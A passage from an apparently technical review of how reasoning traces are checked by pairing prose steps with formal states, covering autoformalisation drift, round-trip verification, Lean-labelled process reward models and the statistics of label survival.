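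The method needs a narrow grammar because every sentence must correspond to exactly one formula. One of PrOntoQA's sentence patterns is "All mammals are not cold-blooded". In everyday English, this could mean that no mammal is cold-blooded or just that not all of them are, but PrOntoQA's parser always reads it as

$$\forall x\,(\text{mammal}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{cold\_blooded}(x)).$$

A parser for ordinary prose would have to guess what the writer meant, and a wrong guess could make a valid step look invalid. It would also have to recognise that "Fae lives on meat" probably means that Fae is a carnivore, and decide whether "Fae is a cat and therefore a carnivore, so she won't eat grass" is one step or two. The validity and atomicity labels would then depend partly on the parser's interpretation.

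### Formal steps that a prover can reward

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* presents PRoSFI, a method that allows freer prose by having the model write its own formal version of its reasoning. The model first reasons in ordinary language, then summarises that reasoning as a list of steps in JSON. Each step contains an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it depends on (fewer than five), one conclusion written as a formula, and the name of a rule.

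In one problem, Hattie has moral courage (h3), everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles (h4), and Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for hers (h1). The model has to decide whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect. Without the rule names, its list looks like this:

```
s1:            from h3, h4    stands_up_for_principles Hattie
h_goal_false:  from h1, s1    ¬(¬gains_community_respect Hattie)
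```

An automated prover checks whether each conclusion follows from the listed dependencies, so the model does not have to write the proofs itself. The researchers also had the model write complete proofs in Lean, a formal proof language, but few ran successfully. Those that did typically used one general-purpose command that had little to do with the written reasoning.

During reinforcement learning, the model receives the reward

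$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if the answer is correct and every step passes,} \\ 0.3 & \text{if the answer is correct but some step fails,} \\ 0.1 & \text{if only the format is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a synthetic logic data set, and compared PRoSFI with a reward based only on format and the final answer. They tested the models on hard problems and on a new set of harder ones. In the next table, "sound" means that the answer was correct and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning valid.

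| Training | Hard: correct | Hard: sound | Harder: correct | Harder: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Rewarding only the answer produced a model that usually reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. In one case, it concluded that someone was selfless because she was not self-centred. The problem treated the two as separate properties and no premise connected them, so a prover would reject the step, even though it sounds reasonable in English. PRoSFI also helped on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With eight people, one more than in any training puzzle, it raised the share of sound solutions from 47.9 to 80.9 percent.

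The prompts may account for part of the difference. PRoSFI's prompt gives every premise in both English and logic, so the model doesn't have to translate them. The main text describes the baseline's prompt as containing formal premises too, but the version printed in the appendix has only English. If the appendix is right, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of seeing the formulas.

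The researchers checked the judge by hand on only ten outputs from each method. The judge was right about all ten baseline outputs but slightly too strict with the PRoSFI outputs, two of which had only minor faults, such as an unnecessary premise. Five other PRoSFI outputs contained invalid deductions, so the method did not reliably produce sound reasoning in this small sample.

PrOntoQA's parser reads the sentences, but PRoSFI's prover reads only the list. The researchers acknowledge that the list may omit some of the reasoning. In the Hattie example, the prose contains the conclusion that she gains community respect, followed by a rejection of the opposite. The list skips that conclusion and goes directly to the double negation. The omission is harmless here, but the reward would have been the same if the missing sentence had been false.

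## Where does the tie between sentence and state break?

The next table lists seven kinds of mismatch between a sentence and the state beside it. Two examples have already come up: an invented reason for backtracking in a search, and a question about an intervention worded as one about an observation. Most of the table's examples build on the pencil problem, in which the owner starts with $p = 12$ pencils and has $q = 7$ after giving away five.

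| Break | Recorded state | Sentence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed value or quantifier | For every box, some child owns it | "One child owns every box." | Documented |
| Omitted condition | If a box is full, it holds 4 pencils | "Each box holds four pencils." | Documented |
| Added claim | q = 7 | "Seven sharp pencils remain." | Documented |
| Merged states | p = 12, then q = 7 | "Giving away five leaves seven." | Merging documented, effect on labels inferred |
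| Unclear reference | 2 of the remaining 7 are broken | "Five go to a friend and seven remain. Two of them are broken." | Documented in one example |
| Silently corrected error | p = 13 (a planted error) | "Three boxes of four make twelve." | Inferred, with one related example |
| Unaligned text | None | "Multiplying is quicker than counting." | Documented |

An entry is "documented" if a published study counts such cases or gives an example. The inferred entries follow from how the methods work, but the studies below do not measure how often these cases occur.

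One sentence can express two states, so merging is not always a fault. But "Giving away five leaves seven" omits the 12. Suppose the generator had planted an error in the multiplication, giving $p = 13$ and $q = 8$. The multiplication would be invalid and the subtraction valid, but the text would have only one sentence, "Giving away five leaves eight", and neither label would describe it properly.

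In a silent correction, the sentence is more accurate than the state. A language model trained on a lot of arithmetic may write "twelve" when the record wrongly contains 13. The text is then correct, but the data set still labels the step as an error.

Added claims are harder to find than unaligned text, because the alignment already marks unaligned text as having no state. The word "sharp", for example, is in a sentence that also expresses a state, so a checker that looks up $q = 7$ may pass the whole sentence.

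### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

Most of the measured evidence comes from autoformalisation, which means translating ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean. A verbaliser translates in the opposite direction, so the error rates do not carry over directly. The kinds of error are still informative because some, such as a misplaced quantifier, can occur in both directions.

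Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For a function $f$ on a set $K$ of real numbers, the conclusion should be

$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K : \; f(y) \le f(x).$$

Swapping the quantifiers gives

$$\forall y \in K \;\; \exists x \in K : \; f(y) \le f(x).$$

The second formula is true of every function, since we can always choose $x = y$. Lean accepts it as well-formed and can easily prove it, so neither test shows that the theorem has changed.

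Another version omits the condition that $K is not empty, which makes the statement false. The English sentence also omits this condition, because mathematicians take it for granted. A verbaliser that turned the correct formal theorem into this familiar sentence would drop the condition, and few readers would notice.

Mohammad and Sheikh sort drift into four classes. Three are changed quantifiers, dropped hypotheses and type coercion, in which an object changes its mathematical type. The running text refers to the fourth only by the symbol $\Delta_C$. In a pilot study of 400 outputs from an autoformaliser, the four classes covered 94 percent of the outputs that people labelled as drifted. The appendix gives a drift rate of 19 percent for the pilot, which would mean about 76 drifted outputs, all from one system. That is enough to show that the classes are common, but not that they cover nearly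 everything that can go wrong in other kinds of text.

### Testing a statement by its consequences

To detect drift, Mohammad and Sheikh test what a formal statement implies. A language model reads the English theorem and proposes other statements, called probes, with a prediction of how each should relate to the theorem. A prover then finds the probes that follow from the formal statement $F$ and those that imply it:

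$$\Phi_F^+ = \{P : F \rightarrow P\}, \qquad \Phi_F^- = \{P : P \rightarrow F\}.$$

Both sets matter because a formal statement that is too strong still implies everything the intended theorem does, so checking only for those consequences would miss the difference.

The method caught 89.6 percent of the drifted statements in a benchmark of altered theorems, with false alarms on 3 percent of the faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a language-model judge caught 63.3 percent. Back-translation, which translates the formal statement into English and compares it with the original, caught 58.9 percent. Among the classes of meaning error that survive type-checking, type coercion was the hardest, and back-translation caught only 40 percent of the type-coercion cases.

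Fixed rules produced the errors in this benchmark, and the method's probes are made by applying similar changes to the English text, which probably helps it. A test on 384 outputs from a real autoformaliser is more reassuring, as the method's agreement with expert labels was 0.77 (kappa, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 between the two experts and 0.58 for the language-model judge.

The underlying definition is too permissive, however. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formal statement as faithful if Lean's mathematical library is enough to prove it equivalent to a version that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two theorems provable from the library are equivalent in this sense, because each can be proved whether or not we assume the other. Taken literally, the definition would accept the trivial formula with the swapped quantifiers as a faithful version of the original theorem.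 The method can still work in practice because it gives the prover only 30 seconds per query, which rules out many of these irrelevant proofs.

Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) address this in *ITPEVAL* by requiring the proof to use the assumed statement. They had language models translate theorems between four proof assistants, then checked 322 translations that Lean had accepted. For each one, they assumed the translation and tried to prove a reference version, then tried the reverse. Both directions succeeded for 174 translations, or 54.0 percent. The translations involved no English, so ambiguous prose cannot explain the failures.

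The true share of correct translations is probably higher, since the search for proofs is deliberately limited. Wu and colleagues print three examples of failures and acknowledge that two are false alarms. They present the third, which writes $x - y = 14238$ using whole numbers instead of integers, as a real change of meaning, but it appears to be a false alarm too. Whole-number subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so $3 - 5$ gives 0, but it agrees with integer subtraction whenever $x$ is larger than $y$, as it must be for the result to be 14,238.

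### Drift that no probe detects

Mohammad and Sheikh also describe "convention drift", in which the formal statement follows a different convention from the text but every probe gives the same result. Their example is "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective." A group is a set with an operation that can always be undone, and a homomorphism is a map that preserves the operation. The theorem means that if only the identity element maps to the identity, no two elements map to the same place. The formal version used a monoid, whose operation may not always be undoable, instead of a group, and the method accepted it.

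This change is more serious than a difference of convention because, with the usual definition of a kernel, the theorem is false for maps that start from a monoid. For example, the map from pairs of natural numbers under addition that sends $(a, b)$ to $a + b$ sends only $(0, 0)$ to 0, but it sends both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to 1. The formal version had dropped a necessary condition, and a probe based on this example could have exposed the omission.

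A separate test, which compares the types in the formal statement with those expected from the English, did flag the mismatch. A prover cannot detect some conventions, because they change how a statement is written but not what follows from it. But failing to find a difference with a limited set of probes does not show that a case is of this kind.

### Formal proofs put into prose

*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) describes a verbaliser, which translates Lean proofs into natural language. The system extracts the state before and after each command, then chooses a template for that kind of command, such as "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]." OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini fills the slots, using English descriptions of the theorems involved.

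One of the researchers graded 1,242 steps by hand. The next table compares results with and without the templates. The model had the theorem descriptions in both cases.

| Grade | With templates | Without templates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.05% | 53.95% |
| Wrong content | 5.15% | 2.50% |
| Missing or unclear content | 1.50% | 18.80% |
| Unnecessary content | 3.87% | 24.40% |
| Untranslated formal notation | 0.40% | 0.40% |

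Templates greatly reduced omissions and additions but doubled the share of steps with wrong content. Hattrori and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra detail that templates require. Without a template, the model often left out variables and theorems that it might have got wrong. Removing the theorem descriptions while keeping the templates raised the share of steps with wrong content to 8.05 percent.

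Each step received only one grade, and wrong content took priority over missing content, which took priority over unnecessary content. The figures for missing and unnecessary content may therefore be too low. They also depend on one grader's view of what a sentence needs to include.

The system then combines the step descriptions into a readable proof. When the model summarised all the steps at once, 4 of 17 proofs contained new reasoning or serious logical faults. When it summarised each part of the proof separately and then combined the summaries, the researchers found no such problems.

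One of the published summaries also refers to a step it never states. The proof shows that the greatest lower bound of the positive real numbers, written $\inf P$, is zero. Near the end, it cites "the prior conclusion that inf P ≥ 0", but the earlier text states only that zero is a lower bound and that a greatest lower bound exists. A mathematician can easily fill the gap, but a program looking for the earlier step would not find it. This resembles the non-local errors in typed traces, where the problem is in the connection between steps.

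### The round-trip check

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, apply a round-trip check to 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the rule $x$ into a formula $y$.
2. The model translates $y$ back into English, giving $x'$.
3. The model translates $x'$ into a new formula $y'$, without seeing $x$ or $y$.
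4. A solver searches for a situation in which $y$ and $y'$ have different truth values. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

In symbols,

$$x \rightarrow y \rightarrow x' \rightarrow y', \qquad \text{then test whether } y \equiv y'.$$

Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement between the formulas "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary in the sense that if all three translations preserve the meaning, $y$ and $y'$ must be equivalent. To see why it is not sufficient, suppose the rule is "Drivers must stop at a red light unless an officer waves them through":

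```
y:   red light → stop                       (exception lost)
x':  "Drivers must stop at a red light."
y':  red light → stop
```

The rule passes although $y$ is wrong. The model never compares $y'$ with the original rule, so once the exception is lost, accurate translations will preserve the mistake. More reliable translators would make this problem worse because they would be less likely to change an error in $y$.

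A failed check is also limited evidence against $y$. It shows that the translation from $y$ to $x'$ or the one from $x'$ to $y'$ changed the meaning, but $y$ itself may be correct. One of the researchers compared 25 rules with their formulas without knowing which had passed. The formula was faithful for 13 of the 14 rules that passed and for 8 of the 11 that failed, and the other four formulas had minor faults. This is a small sample from one reader, but it suggests that $y$ is often faithful even when the check fails.

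Wu and colleagues give a mathematical example of the blind spot. The problem gives the logarithms of a positive number $w$ to the bases $x$, $y$ and $xyz$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ exceed 1, and the task is to find its logarithm to the base $z$. The reference version in Lean uses whole numbers, but the first translation by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used real numbers. The English description did not mention the type of number, and the next Lean version used real numbers again. The generated versions agreed, so only comparison with the reference revealed the change.

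Real numbers may well have been the better choice, though, since the original English never specifies whole numbers. A theorem about all real numbers above 1 also covers the whole numbers above 1, so the real-number version is stronger, not weaker as Wu and colleagues describe it. The example shows that a round trip cannot detect a change made in the first translation, whether or not the change is a mistake.

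### When the English hides the difference

Some checks stop after translating back into English and compare the result with the original text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) does this for requirements on Java code. One example requires that after a program inserts an element at a position in a list, the value at that position is the inserted element.

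A candidate formula for this requirement crashed if the inserted value was `null`, Java's marker for the absence of an object. A language model described the formula in English as requiring that the element at the position "equals the inserted element". A model then compared this description with the original requirement and gave it a perfect score of 1.0. The description didn't show the fault because "equals" fits both a comparison that handles `null` and one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues found the fault by running the formula on automatically generated tests.

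Another candidate also scored 1.0, even though an extra parenthesis kept it from compiling. The model had apparently described the formula as if the parenthesis were not there. The table at the start of this section lists this case as the related example of silent correction. Because the error was a stray symbol, we can't infer from this case how often a model would correct a planted reasoning error.

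A hybrid trace allows a better round trip because the trip can start from a recorded state. The verbaliser writes a sentence from that state, a translator turns the sentence back into a state, and a program compares the result with the original. Amrollahi and colleagues mention work by Karia and colleagues that uses this order to measure how well models translate. If the planted state is $p = 13$ and the sentence contains "twelve", an accurate translator will return 12, and the comparison will reveal the silent correction.

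Some breaks would still go undetected. A translator might fill in an omitted condition by convention, as a mathematician would assume that the set is non-empty. It might also guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence, or ignore the word "sharp" because the formal language can't express it.

### What round-trip repair improves

When two formulas disagree, Amrollahi and colleagues ask a language model to identify the translation that first changed the meaning. The system redoes that translation and any that follow it, for up to three rounds. They compare this targeted repair with restarting from the original rule. The table shows the percentage of rules that passed.

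| Rules | Translator | No repair | Starting again | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.2 did worse with targeted repair because it nearly always attributed failures to the translation from $x$ to $y$. When Claude made the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the pass rates rose to 90.7 percent for traffic and 94.7 percent for wildlife. The small advantage of targeted repair for Claude on wildlife rules disappeared in two repeat runs.

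These gains are in agreement between formulas, which the repair process directly aims for. To measure meaning separately, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare $x$ with $x'$ and flag pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory. Across all their experiments, it flagged about 16 percent of the rules that passed.

Their counts, added up across the table's four rows, make repair look less encouraging. Before targeted repair, 258 of 453 results passed, and the model flagged 39 of those 258, or 15.1 percent. Afterwards, 378 passed and it flagged 57 of them, again 15.1 percent. Flagged results, including failures, fell only from 86 to 80.

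One likely reason is that Claude attributed the mismatch to the translation from $x'$ to $y'$ in more than half of the repair rounds. Redoing only this translation can make the formulas agree, but it leaves $y$ and $x'$ unchanged. Some of those repairs will have removed false alarms about a correct $y$, which is useful but doesn't make the formula more faithful. The fall of six is only a rough estimate because wording can mislead the model that produces the flags. The check is still somewhat informative, since the model flagged 31 percent of the results that still failed after repair, about twice the rate among those that passed.

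For 26 of the rules, no repair method worked. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring causes: the formal vocabulary lacked a needed term, or the rule combined several "and" and "or" conditions, contained an exception, or had a numerical limit that depended on something else. The last three would probably also be difficult for a verbaliser, because its sentence must make clear which condition applies to which part of the rule.

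### Executing steps and judging the rest

VeryTrace, the system that Zhong and colleagues built to translate free-text reasoning into typed steps, might turn part of the pencil problem into this, in simplified form:

```
ASSUME    boxes = 3, per_box = 4, given_away = 5
COMPUTE   p = boxes * per_box       recorded result: 12
COMPUTE   q = p - given_away        recorded result: 7
CONCLUDE  7 pencils remain
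```

A program evaluates each `COMPUTE` step and compares the result with the recorded one. It also checks that every step depends only on facts already available, and that the states satisfy any conditions the translator wrote as code. Some conditions must hold in every state, such as a robot never entering a forbidden cell, while others apply only to the final state.

Logical inferences use the `DEDUCE` type. Each of these steps must name a pattern, such as inferring $x = z$ from $x = y$ and $y = z$, or use an unstructured option if no pattern fits. A language model judges the inferences that a program cannot test and any conditions left in ordinary language. If a check fails, the system identifies the faulty step and prompts the original model to revise its reasoning.

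Zhong and colleagues report that this process improved final answers over zero-shot prompting (asking the model without worked examples) in competition mathematics, robot planning and kinship reasoning. The improvement comes from the whole process, including the chance to revise, so it does not show how accurate the translations were. A program could check most computation steps in mathematics but very few in kinship reasoning, so the kinship results depend far more on the language model's judgement.

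Even the executed steps depend on a language model, because it translates the prose into calculations. If the text were "Add three and four to get twelve" and the translator wrote `3 * 4`, the program would confirm the result even though the text describes addition. If the separate pass that extracts the problem's conditions misses one, the program never receives it. With a hybrid trace, the checker could take the conditions from the generator and compare each translated step with the recorded state, but the translator would still have to interpret each sentence correctly.

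## How many step labels survive the rewriting into language?

A generator can label every step correctly, but its labels describe the symbolic states. Once a verbaliser has turned a state into a sentence, the label may no longer be true of the text. Label survival is the share of labels that are still true. If the generator gives step $i$ the label $\ell_i$ (valid or invalid) and the finished sentence deserves the label $\ell_i'$, then for $N$ steps

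$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i = \ell_i'],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not.

Label survival is a weaker requirement than agreement between the text and the state. If the state records 7 pencils and the sentence is "More than five pencils remain", the sentence leaves out the exact number, but the label "valid" is still correct.

Nobody knows $\ell_i'$ for a whole data set, so a researcher has to estimate $S$ from a sample. An auditor labels $n$ randomly chosen sentences without seeing the generator's labels, and the researcher counts the $k$ matches. The estimate is $\hat{p} = k/n$, and its 95 percent interval is roughly

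$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

### What 91.5 percent can mean

The audit by Jung and colleagues comes close to such an estimate. In it, OpenAI's o3 judged 91.5 percent of 200 samples of rewritten program logs to be free of errors. All the states came from a program that ran successfully, so every step is in effect labeled "valid", and a label is lost when the rewritten sentence is false. With $\hat{p} = 0.915$ and $n = 200$, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 87.6 to 95.4 percent.

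The figure appears to count whole traces, not single steps, and the difference matters a lot. If each trace has ten steps that survive independently with the same probability $s$, then

$$s^{10} = 0.915, \qquad s = 0.915^{1/10} \approx 0.991.$$

About 99.1 percent of the steps would survive the rewriting. The same calculation gives 96.9 percent for the reasoning that the teacher model wrote without a log. But if the 91.5 percent figure applied to single steps, only about 41 percent of ten-step traces would be free of errors.

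Assuming that steps fail independently also gives close to the highest possible survival rate. Seventeen of the 200 samples failed. If every sample was a ten-step trace and each failed one had exactly one false step, 17 of the 2,000 steps would be false and 99.15 percent would survive. If every step in the failed traces was false, only 91.5 percent would survive. The true rate is probably nearer the higher figure, but a value miscopied early in a trace can make several later sentences false.

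A model judge adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Let $a$ be the share of faulty traces that the judge catches and $b$ the share of sound traces that it wrongly faults. If a share $q$ of the traces passes, the true share of sound traces is

$$p = \frac{q - 1 + a}{a - b}.$$

If the judge catches 60 percent of the faulty traces and never faults a sound one, a pass rate of 91.5 percent means that only 85.8 percent of the traces are sound. If it catches 80 percent and wrongly faults 5 percent of the sound ones, 95.3 percent are sound. These error rates are hypothetical, because Jung and colleagues did not compare o3 with human graders. Auditing more traces with the same judge would narrow the interval but would not correct the bias from its errors. To correct that, people would have to re-check some of the traces the judge passed and some it failed.

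### Why rare errors suffer most

When wrong steps are rare, the survival rate can be high despite a serious problem. For example, a verbaliser might silently correct 5 percent of the wrong steps and introduce a mistake into 1 percent of the right ones. The next table shows the effect on two data sets of 1,000 steps.

| | 100 wrong steps | 10 wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps that stay wrong in the text | 95 | 9.5 |
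| Right steps that become wrong | 9 | 9.9 |
| Wrong sentences in total | 104 | 19.4 |
| Share of wrong sentences labelled wrong | 91% | 49% |
| Label survival | 98.6% | 99.0% |

In the data set with only 10 wrong steps, the labels miss about half of the wrong sentences, although overall survival is slightly higher. The verbaliser is equally accurate in both cases. There are simply many more right steps for it to spoil, so its own mistakes become as common as the planted ones. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the steps is wrong, and the verbaliser corrects a share $c$ of the wrong steps and corrupts a share $d$ of the right ones, the labels catch

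$$\frac{\pi(1-c)}{\pi(1-c) + (1-\pi)d}$$

of the wrong sentences.

An audit should therefore report survival separately for the two kinds of label. A random sample of 200 steps from the second data set would contain about two wrong ones, far too few to estimate $c$. Sampling the wrong steps more heavily solves that problem, but $d$ remains hard to estimate because 200 right steps would contain only about two corrupted ones, too few to distinguish a corruption rate of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent. With 10 wrong steps in 1,000, 66 percent of the wrong sentences would be labeled wrong at the lower rate and 32 percent at the higher one.

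### Leaving the formal text alone

One way to preserve the labels is to skip the rewriting into natural language. In FoVer (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*), small language models write solutions in formal notation and a program labels each step. The labels are then used to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

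For logic problems, the automated solver Z3 tests whether a step's premises could be true while its conclusion is false, which would make the step invalid. For school mathematics, the proof assistant Isabelle checks one step at a time. The keyword `sorry` replaces the proofs of all the other steps and makes Isabelle accept them without proof, so an error elsewhere does not affect the step under test. Half of the 40,000 steps in the final data set are wrong, which avoids the problem of rare errors.

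The main paper describes no separate audit of the labels. One is less necessary here because the model reads the same text that the solver checks. A label can still be correct for the formal step when the problem itself was badly translated. In one published example, a proof derives that Simon's age in 2010 is 57 + (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which would make him over 2,000 years old. Isabelle accepts the step because it follows from the theorem's premises, although those premises cannot accurately describe anyone's age.

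Without the verbaliser, a model trained on formal notation may not be able to judge ordinary prose. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people marked the first error. They measured how often a model scores a randomly chosen correct step higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50 percent. Training raised this figure from 67.4 to 77.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9 to 85.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

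The benefit was smaller when the models had to pick the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 54.7 percent with the Llama model and from 64.8 to 66.2 percent with the Qwen model. Formal training may also have made the checkers too strict. Rounding, for example, would be an error in a formal proof but is usually harmless in a worked solution. When a solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, the Llama model scored the step 1.00 before this training and 0.68 after it.

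### Labelling prose with Lean

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels proof steps written in ordinary prose. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in a single attempt, pairing each sentence with a line of Lean. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so the errors are ones it made while trying to prove the theorem. If a line fails, a second model call decides whether the mathematics or only the formal syntax is at fault, and may repair the syntax once. If the whole proof compiles, the second call checks that the sentences match the formal lines. The training data includes the sentences and their labels but not the Lean code.

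This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The same model writes each sentence and its formal line together, so no verbaliser rewrites a finished state. The risk is still the same, because the label comes from the formal line and the trained checker receives only the sentence.

To audit the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a sample of proofs without the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. "Correct" labels therefore seem to survive almost always, while "incorrect" labels are much less reliable. A line of Lean can fail for many reasons unrelated to the sentence beside it.

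A second audit looked at the first failing step in proofs with different kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Steps that Opus 5 judged sound | In the final data? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | 28 of 30 | No |
| Theorem misapplied | 26 of 30 | No |
| Other | 26 of 30 | No |
| Automation misused | 23 of 30 | No |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | Yes |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | Yes |

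Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues were right to remove the kinds of error that concern the formalisation, but the judge still considered 43 percent of the steps in the two largest remaining classes sound. The samples are small, so the interval for each class is wide, from about 26 to 61 percent. The researchers attribute most of these cases to sound steps whose Lean line failed for formal reasons. A false flag also affects the labels of later steps, because the data set marks every step after the first failure as incorrect.

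The judge can be wrong too, but one of the paper's examples supports its verdict. The theorem concerns 1,985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. Step 5 is an argument by induction that one can keep removing pairs whose product is a perfect square until at most 512 numbers remain. Lean failed at this step, so its label is "incorrect". Yet the argument in the sentence appears sound, because among more than 512 such numbers, two must multiply to a square, so there is always another pair to remove.

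The Lean version seems to make a stronger claim. It identifies each pair by the square root of its product, so 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 would count only once, because both have the root 4. The prose starts counting this way in step 6, the first step that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol flag. The benchmark counts both models as wrong, and the paper presents the case as a success for a version of its own verifier, which flags step 5.

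The next table compares three versions of Qwen3-4B. PRM800K is a large set of solutions with human step labels. Each benchmark has its own measure, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
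| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The result on LeanPRM-Bench is the hardest to interpret, because the benchmark's labels come from the same process as the training data. A model could score well by learning which sentences tend to accompany a failed Lean line. The gains on the other benchmarks are better evidence that a model learns something about mathematics from the labels, despite the noise. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a model on the same proofs with labels from a language-model judge, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from practising on proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

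The LeanPRM paper attributes the weak result on ProcessBench mainly to different labelling rules. LeanPRM marks a step as incorrect if it is true but unjustified, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. The paper does not test this explanation directly.

### Checking the meaning before trusting the proof

If a formal line can differ from its sentence, one remedy is to compare the two before using Lean's verdict. FaithSieve, a system that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built to find the first error in a written proof, does this with a language model. It breaks the proof into small steps, picks out suspicious ones, and turns each into a claim to check. A program evaluates purely numerical claims. For the rest, a model writes a Lean statement $\hat{m}$ of the claim $m$, and a semantic checker scores how well the meaning survived, given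 the context $C$:

$$S_{\text{faith}}(m, \hat{m}; C) = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}}.$$

The three scores run from 0 to 1. $S_{\text{prem}}$ measures how well the Lean statement preserves the premises, $S_{\text{conc}}$ does the same for the conclusion, and $S_{\text{hol}}$ penalises broader faults such as a reversed implication. If the statement drops one of two premises but is otherwise perfect, $S_{\text{prem}}$ is 0.5 and the total is about 0.71. When a score is too low, the model revises the statement. FaithSieve treats the result as inconclusive if the statement never passes, or if the proof attempt fails or runs out of time. This avoids the false alarms caused by counting failed proofs as errors.

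The check on meaning made a large difference. The next table shows how often different versions, all using GPT-5.4, gave exactly the right verdict on 350 olympiad problems. For a faulty proof, the verdict had to name the first wrong step that human experts had marked.

| Version | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Model judges the whole proof directly | 72.3% |
| Small steps, no formal evidence | 73.4% |
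| Formal evidence with the meaning check disabled or loosened | 70.9% |
| Complete system | 81.4% |

Lean's verdicts slightly reduced accuracy when the statements did not have to pass the full check. A proof of the wrong statement looks like strong evidence, so it can override a sensible judgement about the prose. On 200 university-level problems, the complete system got 84.5 percent exactly right, compared with 75.0 percent for direct judging. It used about 125,000 tokens per problem, while a single direct judgement used 900.

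Two human experts reviewed 135 Lean statements to see how reliable the semantic checker was. It accepted 105 of the 115 faithful statements, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. The errors it missed included added assumptions, weakened claims, and statements that were trivially true. Of the accepted statements, 89 percent were faithful, only slightly more than the 85 percent in the whole sample.

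This is hard to reconcile with the 10-point loss when the check was relaxed. Twenty unfaithful statements are a small sample and may not be typical of those the checker blocks during a run. Whatever the reason, a passing score does not guarantee that the meaning survived.

FaithSieve also measures how often errors survive when a language model rewrites a proof, which is rarely measured. The model rewords the proof to split it into small steps and is told not to correct any mistakes. Human experts found that the first error survived in 43 of 50 proofs. The 14 percent loss is nearly three times the correction rate in the invented example, although some of the lost errors may have moved to another step without being corrected. With only 50 proofs, the true survival rate could be from about 76 to 96 percent.

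### When the text comes from a student

The systems above work on proofs that language models wrote in numbered steps. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to undergraduates' proofs, which may be handwritten, ambiguous or unfinished. The system translates each step into Lean, checks it, and translates the result back into English. A student can click on a step to see how the system interpreted it and judge whether the meaning survived.

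LeanSide marks a claim green if Lean verifies it, and otherwise yellow with an error message. A sound claim could therefore get a warning because of a bad translation or a failed proof search, much like the false flags in LeanPRM. Guo and colleagues ran a study with 23 participants alongside a classroom deployment to see whether and how students used the feedback to revise their proofs, rather than to measure how often the warnings were right.

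The share of LeanSide's warnings that are false depends on how many proofs are faulty. If it catches every faulty proof, a class that hands in 100 correct proofs and 100 faulty ones will get about 127 warnings, 27 of them false. With the same 100 correct proofs but only 10 faulty ones, about 27 of the 37 warnings will be false. Rare errors make warnings less reliable here too, even though no verbaliser has corrupted anything.

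### What each label is about

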